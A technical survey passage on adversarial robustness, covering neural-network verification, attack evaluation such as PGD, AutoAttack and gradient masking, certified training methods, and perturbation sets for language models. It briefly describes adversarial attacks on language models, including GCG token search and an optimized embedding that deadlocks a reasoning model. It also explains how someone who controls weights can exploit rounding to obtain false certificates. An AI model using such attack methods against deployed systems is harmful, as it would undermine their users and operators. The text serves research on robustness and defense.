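Proving robustness can be slow even for networks trained to be easy to verify. For VNN-COMP 2026, Kaulen prepared six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that went on to win the contest, on 10,000 test images for each. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per image without finishing, and these alone took about 35 days of computing. The contest report calls complete verification a "major computational bottleneck" for further progress on certified networks.

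The timeouts can also make it unclear which network is more robust. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04% of images for one network and 60.28% for a wider version of it. But it timed out on 6.58% of images for the first and 14.33% for the second. If both networks were robust on all of those images, the wider one would be ahead, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

The contest used 60 of these checks, chosen to range from easy to unsolved. α,β-CROWN solved 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then tries bounds that take relatively little compute, found 11 counterexamples and no proofs. On these networks, PGD found as many failures as the best verifier, and nearly all the difficulty was in finding proofs.

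A proof also depends on the program that produces it. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winning tool, and 94 for the tool in fourth place. Rounding is a subtler source of error, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks round every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that had a computer-checked proof of correctness for exact arithmetic. On three ordinary networks, a search found no false certificate for any test image at the usual ℓ2 radii. Murray then changed the networks' biases to magnify the rounding errors, which barely affected accuracy. After this change, the certifier issued false certificates for at least 24 of the 9,549 digits and at least 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 images it certified. Rounding errors are a small worry for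 a network from a trusted source, but someone who controls the weights can exploit them.

### Testing without a proof

For most networks of practical size, the only available measure of robustness is accuracy under attack, which depends on how hard the tester tried. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because the tester has to show that no attack works. It advises testers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, because a system that fails on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests.

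More steps and restarts can strengthen PGD, but they do not fix every weakness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify two weaknesses that cause PGD to overestimate robustness, one of which is its fixed step size. In their tests, the loss stopped rising after a few steps for all but very small step sizes, so a count of 1,000 steps is little evidence of an attack's strength.

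The other weakness is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. If a network gives three labels the scores 8, 5 and 2, and the first label is correct, its probability is about 95% and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it brings the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the network is no more robust than before. Croce and Hein propose a loss equal to minus the gap between the correct score and the best wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In this example, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication.

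AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein built from these repairs, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss starts with steps of 2ε and halves them whenever progress stalls, going back each time to the best point so far.
- The same method with the new loss tries to push each image toward nine different wrong labels in turn.
- An attack called FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label.
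- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the suite fail. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from published defenses, and all but one had lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks. The original PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the full suite.

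AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). AutoAttack's creators recommend it as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses whose inventors had already tried to design attacks against them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adapting an attack to a defense cannot be automated. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack can therefore expose a weak defense with little effort, but a defense that passes still needs to face an attack designed by someone who has studied how it works.

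### Signs of masked gradients

Many defenses fail in the same way as the one-input network. They remove the gradient that would lead an attack to the model's failures, but leave the failures in place. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

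Their methods adapt the attack to the defense. Some defenses first clean up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run that step as usual but compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Against defenses that add randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

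- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's weights does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the alteration still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

The one-input network shows the last three signs when PGD starts at 0. PGD then finds no failure, however large ε is, while each random sample has a one in eight chance of finding one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on machine learning for voting, reports similar evidence. An attack that could turn any image into any other should have reduced accuracy to 0%, but one network still had 16% accuracy. The researchers took this as a sign of masking and worked on a better attack.

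A network that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues said so when they proposed the list, but others began to treat the list as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against that practice, particularly for defenses that inject random noise into the network.

Athalye and colleagues judged that PGD adversarial training does not mask gradients, and their attacks left the CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy, in line with the original claims. This finding does not necessarily hold for every variant. One-step training can produce a network that resists only the one-step attack, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites evidence that even TRADES masks gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and other settings.

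### Can a PGD-trained network be certified after all?

In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report high certification rates on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with PGD at ε = 8/255. Their system first runs a quick attack, then tries to prove robustness only for the images that survive. This cut the average time per image on handwritten digits from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. The CIFAR-10 network is small, with roughly 191,000 weights, and uses ReLUs without batch normalization. For each radius, they checked 512 random test images, with a limit of 60 seconds per image.

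| ε | In pixel steps of 1/255 | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 82% | 94% |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.004 | 1.02 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.006 | 1.53 | 1% | 67% |
| 0.008 | 2.04 | 0% | 58% |

The headline 94% is for the smallest radius, an ε of 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, so no other storable image lies inside the ball. The network without adversarial training reached 82% at the same radius. The larger radii are better evidence for PGD training, because at 0.006 it raised the figure from 1% to 67%.

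There are two reasons to be cautious about the results. First, a true certified accuracy of 94% on CIFAR-10 would be remarkable for such a small network. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the much larger PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 87.3% of clean images correctly. The 94% may instead be the share of images whose predicted label provably stays the same, whether or not it is right, although the formula in the paper refers to the true label. Second, on handwritten digits, the certified share for a network trained with IBP rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. For the same network and images, it should fall as ε grows, because a proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller ball inside it.

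Even taken at face value, these results need not conflict with the near-zero certified accuracy that Mao and colleagues found for PGD training. Mao and colleagues mostly tested larger perturbations. The two studies overlap at 2/255, which is almost exactly 0.008, and there the verifier Mao and colleagues used certified none of the first ten images. This is unlikely to be chance, since a true rate of 58% would produce ten failures in a row only about once in 6,000 tries. But Mao and colleagues used a seven-layer convolutional network trained at the same radius as the test, while Deshmukh and colleagues trained theirs to resist changes four times as large as the largest they tested. The larger training radius probably left wider margins, which can absorb looser bounds. Deshmukh and colleagues' network was also smaller, so it may have had fewer undecided ReLUs. They trained with PGD at only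 one radius on CIFAR-10, so their results cannot separate the effects of the network and the training radius.

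## Training for a proof, with projected gradient descent as one part

PGD training lowers the loss at the inputs that the attack finds, but it does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight. Certified training includes those bounds in the training loss, which moves the weights toward values that make proofs easier to find. Training on bounds alone greatly lowers clean accuracy, so the most successful methods combine the bounds with a PGD attack.

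### Training on interval bounds alone

The simplest method treats the output of interval bound propagation (IBP) as if it were the network's real output. For each wrong label i, IBP gives an upper bound uᵢ on how far that label's score can exceed the correct label's score anywhere in the perturbation set. The training loss is

L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ)),

which is the usual cross-entropy loss with the bounds in place of the actual score differences. Each uᵢ is at least as large as the true worst case, so L_IBP can never fall below the true worst-case loss. A loss with this property is called a sound bound. It can even serve as a certificate. If L_IBP for an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, then every uᵢ is negative and no allowed alteration changes the answer. But this covers only that image, so every test image still needs its own check.

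However, L_IBP also penalizes failures that cannot happen. Take the network from the previous section whose two ReLU terms cancel, and give both terms a weight w, so that the margin is 0.5 + w · ReLU(x) − w · ReLU(x). The margin is 0.5 for every x and w, but for ε = 1 around x = 0, the IBP lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − w. Training on L_IBP therefore pushes w toward zero, although w never affects an answer. In a real network, this effect, which researchers call over-regularization, also shrinks weights that help to tell the classes apart, so clean accuracy drops.

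In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out how restrictive tight bounds are for networks made only of linear layers. With two layers, interval bound propagation (IBP) is exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden layer contribute with the same sign. If a network that meets this condition has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its overall matrix can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

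Networks with random initial weights are far from meeting this condition. Mao and colleagues measured tightness as the width of the smallest possible box around the outputs divided by the width of IBP's box. At initialization, this ratio shrinks exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. IBP training raises it almost to 1, while PGD training barely changes it. Because the bounds start loose, researchers usually increase ε gradually during training. In De Palma's runs on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, this increase took 80 of the 160 epochs.

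Using a tighter verifier in the loss often makes the result worse. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) report in *Certified Training* that the least precise bounds gave the highest certified accuracy, and cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss harder to minimize. Later evidence is more mixed. In CTBENCH, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a method called CROWN-IBP computes tighter bounds for the final outputs. It certified more CIFAR-10 images than plain IBP training at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%).

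### Combining the attack with the bounds

Müller and colleagues reduced over-regularization by bounding only a small part of the perturbation set. Their method, SABR, computes the loss for each training image in three steps:

1. Run PGD in the full ball to find an input with a high loss.
2. If necessary, move that input inward until a box of radius λε around it fits inside the ball, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
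3. Use IBP to bound the loss over the small box, and train on that bound.

The method is pure IBP training when λ = 1 and becomes PGD training as λ approaches 0. In trained networks, most ReLUs receive negative inputs. Müller and colleagues proved that the average width of a ReLU layer's output box then grows faster than the width of its input box, so shrinking the input box reduces this average more than proportionally.

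The small box can cover very little of the ball. For CIFAR-10, De Palma used λ = 0.7 at a radius of 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255. With 3,072 input values, a box with one hundredth of the ball's radius fills 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴ of the ball's volume. A worse input may lie outside the small box, so the SABR loss is not a sound bound for the whole ball.

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which splits the network in two. IBP bounds the outputs of the first layers over the full ball, and PGD then searches inside the resulting box for values that the remaining layers misclassify. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss because its box is too large, while PGD can underestimate it because it may miss the worst point in the box, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong label, because a single attack on the usual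 loss can end at a correctly classified point even when another point in the box is misclassified.

Training the first layers this way requires a gradient from PGD's point back to IBP's bounds, which ordinary differentiation does not provide. TAPS defines a substitute so that the whole network can train together. If a coordinate of the attack's point lies at the box's lower bound, the full gradient passes to that bound. The share falls linearly to zero at the middle of the box, and the upper bound works the same way. The TAPS loss is not sound either, because IBP's overestimate is not guaranteed to outweigh what PGD misses.

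MTL-IBP is simpler and takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L = (1 − τ) · L_PGD + τ · L_IBP.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) proved that this loss is "expressive", meaning that it rises continuously from the PGD loss at τ = 0 to the IBP bound at τ = 1. For any τ below 1, the loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is not sound. The best τ depends strongly on the radius. The paper's experiments used τ = 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255, where the attack also searched a ball 2.1 times larger than the target.

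The two one-input networks from the previous section show how each loss can go wrong. The fragile network has margin 0.5 − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) and fails at x = 1, while the robust network has margin 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) and never fails. For both, the clean input is 0, ε is 1 and PGD starts at 0. SABR uses λ = 0.1, and MTL-IBP uses τ = 0.5.

| Loss | Fragile network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
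| True worst case | 0.974 | 0.474 |
| PGD | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| IBP | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| SABR | 0.474 | 0.513 |
| TAPS | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.724 | 0.724 |

On the fragile network, SABR misses the failure, as PGD does. Its attack stays at 0, so the small box covers only the range from −0.1 to 0.1, where the network is correct. TAPS finds the failure because its attack starts after the ReLU, beyond the flat region that stopped PGD. On the robust network, TAPS has the same problem as IBP because its attack can vary the two ReLU outputs independently. MTL-IBP's estimate is too low for the fragile network and too high for the robust one.

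A low training loss from SABR, TAPS or MTL-IBP therefore does not prove that the network is robust, even on the training images. A sound verifier has to check the finished network, one image at a time. These methods regularize the network less than pure IBP training does, so IBP bounds are often too loose for this check, and researchers use branch and bound instead.

### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

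Before CTBENCH, papers often copied results for competing methods from earlier publications, even though the verifiers, time limits and training schedules differed. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, using the same seven-layer convolutional network and branch-and-bound verifier for each. They tuned each method's settings and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization. To limit overfitting, they adjusted a penalty on large weights until training and validation results roughly matched.

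Ordinary training of this network gives 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the table below, all figures are percentages, and STAPS is TAPS applied to SABR's small box.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
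| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.69 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.54 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

At a radius of 2/255, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points compared with ordinary training. MTL-IBP lowers it by another 9.9 points but provides proofs for 64% of the images. At 8/255, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 12.6 points and MTL-IBP by another 24.4, so the MTL-IBP network misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered photographs. The drop in accuracy depends on the task as well as the radius. On handwritten digits with a radius of 0.3, MTL-IBP certified 93.9% of images, and its clean accuracy of 98.7% was less than a point below that of ordinary training.

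The benefit of adding PGD to the loss also depends on the radius. At 2/255, MTL-IBP has 8.4 points more certified accuracy and 11.3 points more clean accuracy than pure IBP training. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is still 5.8 points higher, but its certified accuracy is almost the same.

Certified training also gives up five or six points of accuracy under attack at 8/255 compared with adversarial training done well. PGD and MTL-IBP appear level on this measure, but a refined form of adversarial training in the same benchmark reached 42.5%, and De Palma's own PGD-trained network with the same architecture reached 41.6%.

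The "about 0" entries rest on ten test images, none of which the verifier certified within its 1,000-second limit. If the true share were 25%, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time. De Palma provides better evidence from 500 images, with at most 600 seconds for each. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 1.2% of images for a network trained with PGD at 2/255 and none for one trained at 8/255, so the entries for that dataset are about right. But on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes, it certified 17.4% for a PGD-trained network at a radius of 1/255. CTBENCH also lists "about 0" for PGD training on TinyImageNet, but ten images are too few to rule out a share near 17.4%.

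Careful tuning made the differences between methods smaller. In the original papers, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 10.4 points higher than IBP's, but in CTBENCH the gap is 8.4 points. At 8/255 the gap shrank from about 0.5 points to 0.1. The benchmark also weakens the argument for judging a method by how closely its loss matches the true worst case. In the TAPS paper's test on a small three-layer network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. Yet in CTBENCH, TAPS certified fewer images than SABR at 2/255.

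### Learning from a PGD-trained teacher

PGD-trained networks are hard to verify, and certified training makes verification easier but reduces accuracy. Two papers from 2026 try to combine PGD's accuracy with easier verification through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both papers, the teacher is trained with PGD and has the same architecture as the student. The student also trains on IBP bounds, and the verifier only has to check the student.

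De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, which are the values just before the last layer. It starts from CC-IBP, which resembles MTL-IBP but averages the score differences from the attack and the bounds rather than the two losses. CC-Dist adds a penalty for the distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and a range of student features. That range is a mixture of the student's features at the attacked input and the IBP bounds on its features, with the same weights as in CC-IBP.

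At 2/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the noise. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. Students of non-robust teachers did worse, so the gain depends on the teacher's robustness and not only on its accuracy.

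Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, transfer the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, has the same form as MTL-IBP but changes the PGD part. On an attacked image, AD-CERT trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the clean image, rather than to put all the probability on the correct label. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however large the student's margin becomes, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct label 80% and another label 10%, the loss is lowest when the student's scores for the two differ by ln 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with the bounds.

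AD-CERT certified 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, slightly more than CC-Dist, but with lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, its lead is about half a point over the 64.6% that CC-Dist certified in De Palma's own best-known run. Melis and colleagues found a lead of 5.4 points when they compared the two methods directly, but they used the teacher and settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist certified only 59.8% of images. They acknowledge that further tuning could reduce the gap, and identify the teacher as the main remaining difference.

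### The best certified figures in 2026

The six classifiers Kaulen prepared for VNN-COMP 2026 are MTL-IBP networks, according to Ladner and colleagues. The table compares them with the distillation methods and SortNet, a different kind of network.

| Network | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP in CTBENCH | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
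| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP in VNN-COMP 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

Kaulen's network, trained without a teacher, has the highest clean and certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is within 0.4 points of AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher. Better training settings for a method from 2023 therefore achieved at least as much as distillation, although the two could be combined. The comparison is not exact, because the verifiers and time limits differed. De Palma also tuned settings on the test images, as is common in this field, so differences of half a point are weak evidence of which method is better.

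SortNet has a much larger lead at 8/255, where it beats the best ReLU network by almost five points. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If every pixel value moves by at most 8/255, so does every score. The prediction is therefore proven robust whenever the correct label's score exceeds every other score by more than 16/255, and checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network instead of branch and bound.

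This design restricts what the network can learn, and at 2/255 SortNet is far behind on both measures. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it certifies 18.2% of images, compared with 28.4% for the better of Kaulen's two networks. De Palma suspects ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at larger radii. If so, better ways of mixing PGD with IBP will not close the gap at 8/255, and the natural next step is distillation on Lipschitz networks, which De Palma proposes as future work.

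### From small images to large transformers

Almost all of these figures come from one seven-layer convolutional network and small images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, and TinyImageNet images have four times as many. De Palma also trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but reduced the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, CC-Dist reached 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy. Training took about four days on a single GPU, and verification took about twelve days.

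Verification contests have included only very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The two image transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 have two or three layers, three attention heads and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A language model with seven billion parameters is roughly 100,000 times larger. The contest transformers also use batch normalization instead of the usual layer normalization to make verification easier. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60%.

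Depth is one obstacle to closing that gap. Müller and colleagues measured the width of IBP boxes and found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply it by 10 to 100. ReLU layers only partly reverse this growth. Large language models have dozens of transformer blocks, each with several linear layers, so training would have to limit far more growth than in a seven-layer network, and limiting growth causes over-regularization.

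Making networks wider instead of deeper has given mixed results. In their study of IBP training, Mao and colleagues found that extra width raised certified accuracy but extra depth did not. In VNN-COMP 2026, the wider network was slightly better on TinyImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10 at both radii. Timeouts may explain the result at 2/255, but not at 8/255, where the two networks timed out at almost the same rate.

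Attention adds a further difficulty because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the same input, and IBP does not track that dependence. Attention also contains smooth functions, which branch and bound cannot split into two linear cases as it does a ReLU.

Even if a verifier could handle a large language model, it would need a defined set of perturbations to check. A small change to every pixel value is a reasonable model of an attack on a photograph, but someone attacking a language model replaces, adds or deletes whole tokens.

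## Choosing what an attacker may change in a text

For a language model, the natural perturbation set is the set of texts that an attacker might write, but PGD cannot search it.

### Why PGD cannot step from token to token

Each token in a model's vocabulary has a number that serves only as a label. Tokens 1,000 and 1,001 may have nothing in common, and no token lies between them. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but switching from one label to another is not a small change.

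A token can also be written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's position and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes a token substitution as replacing the original token's one-hot vector with the new token's. The whole 1 moves to a new position, so this change has no smaller version either.

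Embeddings are continuous, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them, and an attacker who has the weights can follow it. But converting the result back into tokens is difficult. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, which is close to the usual case, are √2, or about 1.41, apart. An attack that starts at one and moves straight toward the other must cover half that distance, about 0.71, before the second token becomes the nearest. If PGD takes steps of 0.01 and rounds to the nearest token after each one, it returns to the original token every time, and the text never changes.

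Rounding less often does not solve the problem. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a single optimized vector placed in front of a math problem kept a reasoning model writing until it reached its length limit, on all 50 problems tested. Rounding that vector to the nearest token's embedding removed the effect. Neither adding noise during the optimization nor rounding every 300 steps made the attack survive rounding.

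An attacker can still use the gradient to choose which tokens to try. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, then swapping token i for token j changes the loss by roughly (eⱼ − eᵢ) · g, where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two embeddings. This estimate is reliable only when the embeddings are close together, and most are far apart. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack on language models, therefore uses gradients only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the best one.

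### Five kinds of perturbation set

Researchers have replaced the pixel ball with several other sets, and each leaves something out.

| Perturbation set | What the attacker may do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding ball | Move each token's embedding by up to ε | Nearly all token swaps, and any change of length |
| Convex hull of synonyms | Use any weighted average of a word's synonyms | Unlisted words, added or deleted words, new word order |
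| Relaxed one-hot vectors | Use any weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary | Changes of length, and any limit on meaning |
| Hidden states | Add a vector to values inside the network | Any assurance that some text produces those values |
| Discrete search over tokens | Swap, add or delete real tokens under a rule | Texts that the rule forbids or the search misses |

Continuous adversarial training usually uses the embedding ball. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets ε as a fraction of the average length, or norm, of a model's token embeddings. The fraction is 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B and 0.05 for Mistral-7B.

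A synonym hull is built from a list of allowed substitutes for each word. If "film" may become "movie" or "picture", the hull contains every weighted average of the three words' embeddings, including points such as half "movie" and half "picture" that match no word. A bound on the model's output over the hulls therefore covers every combination of the listed words, but it may not cover a synonym that the list leaves out. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, such combinations.

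Relaxed one-hot vectors extend the same idea to the whole vocabulary. The vector may hold any non-negative weights that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", instead of a single 1. PGD can adjust these weights gradually and project them back so that they still add up to 1. But the attacker must eventually choose one token at each position, and a mixture may fool the model even if none of the individual tokens would. The set of allowed vectors also includes every text of the same length, whatever it means, so a separate rule has to preserve the original meaning.

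Attacks on the vectors inside a network are much more powerful than attacks on tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured the difference for Pythia-70m by changing vectors just after the embedding layer, with no limit on the size of the change. An attacker who controlled one token's vector could typically dictate about 24 tokens of output. An attacker limited to real tokens had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate each token of output. Much of this gap comes from how much information the attacker controls. A vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits, while a choice among 50,304 tokens holds about 16 bits.

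Some attackers can influence the embedding vectors without going through tokens. Fort points to systems that insert encoded documents or images directly among the text embeddings, which gives this influence to whoever supplies the document or image. Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden states in later layers. Each hidden state depends on all the text before it, so one perturbation may represent many different edits, but it is hard to tell which text, if any, would produce the perturbed state.

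Discrete search uses only real tokens instead of a continuous set. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) try every allowed replacement at every position, keep the few best texts, and repeat. A replacement is allowed only if the sentence's average word vector stays close to the original and the new text is about as probable as the old one under a language model. On Yelp reviews, changing about 10% of the words lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. In one spam message, swaps such as "petition" for "application" and "recognized" for "accepted" changed the classifier's output from 100% spam to 89% non-spam. However, the search is greedy, so it can miss swaps that work only in combination.

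*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* studies attacks that keep every character of the text and change only how it is split into tokens, with at most k token edits. The meaning cannot change, because a person would see the same text. These attacks require some influence over the tokenization, which a user who can only type text may not have.

### What an embedding ball contains

Whether an embedding ball contains any other token depends on how similar the embeddings are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, written c, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. If two embeddings both have norm n, the squared distance between them is n² + n² − 2n²c. The distance is therefore

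n · √(2 − 2c).

If two token embeddings both have norm n, the second lies within a ball of radius 0.1n around the first only if their cosine similarity is at least 1 − 0.1²/2 = 0.995. For a radius of 0.05n, the cosine must be at least 0.99875. These thresholds are barely lower when the norms differ. The main exception is a token with an unusually short embedding, because the radius ε depends on the average norm. If a token's norm is half the average, a radius of 0.1 times the average norm is 0.2 times the token's own norm, and a cosine of 0.98 can be enough.

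Typical cosines are far from these values. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the embeddings of eight pretrained language models and found that more than 94% of token pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. At equal norms, such tokens are between 1.34 and 1.48 norms apart, at least 13 times the larger radius. The paper also added random noise to embeddings from a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens. The noise had to be about 14 times as long as the embedding before a different token was the closest in direction in half of the cases. An attacker who chooses the direction needs only 0.7 norms, which is still seven times the larger radius.

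*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that most cosines between token embeddings are positive in nearly all the models it examined, sometimes by a wide margin. This makes little difference to what the ball contains, because even at a cosine of 0.5, two embeddings of equal norm are as far apart as that norm.

Averages may not reveal a few close neighbours, so a direct test is more informative. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, ran a one-step PGD attack on the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B for six tasks, including emotion classification and news summaries. They then mapped each altered vector to the token with the highest cosine similarity, and no token changed on any task.

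The attack in this test was weak. Its ε of 0.1 was an absolute limit on the whole input, not a fraction of each token's norm, and the average shift per token was less than 0.01. But the test also measured how close the vectors came to changing token. The original token's cosine similarity was always at least 0.073 higher than the runner-up's, so no other token can have scored above about 0.93. At equal norms, a cosine of 0.93 means a distance of nearly 0.4 norms, about four times the radius that Xhonneux and colleagues used for Gemma. Small embedding attacks can still do damage without changing any token. In Liu and colleagues' robustness tests, PGD on the input lowered one fine-tuned model's average score across the six tasks from 53 to 32.

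In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed the ℓ∞ distance from each token to the nearest other token in BERT-tiny, a small text classifier with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens.

| | ℓ∞ distance to the nearest other token | Multiple of ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest pair in the vocabulary | 0.030 | 15 |
| 10th percentile | 0.072 | 36 |
| Median | 0.106 | 53 |
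| 90th percentile | 0.134 | 67 |

The study verified the model at radii of 0.001 to 0.002. At 0.002 it certified 95 of 100 classifications, but by these measurements each certificate covers only the original text. The smallest radius in Deshmukh and colleagues' image tests likewise included only the original image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates cover attacks on the vectors, not word substitutions.

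Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, writes that letting each coordinate of an embedding move by up to a fixed amount captures synonyms and paraphrases, though relating that amount to text edits requires calibration. In the paper's own calibration, which compared typos, synonyms, antonyms and random word pairs, the certified radius was smaller than the change a typo makes to the embedding.

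Some vocabularies contain near-duplicates. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots the distances between tokens in several models, and for Llama and OLMo the distances extend down to zero. A small ball around one of these tokens may contain another token, but the second token need not be a synonym or even a word.

### Changes that no fixed ball describes

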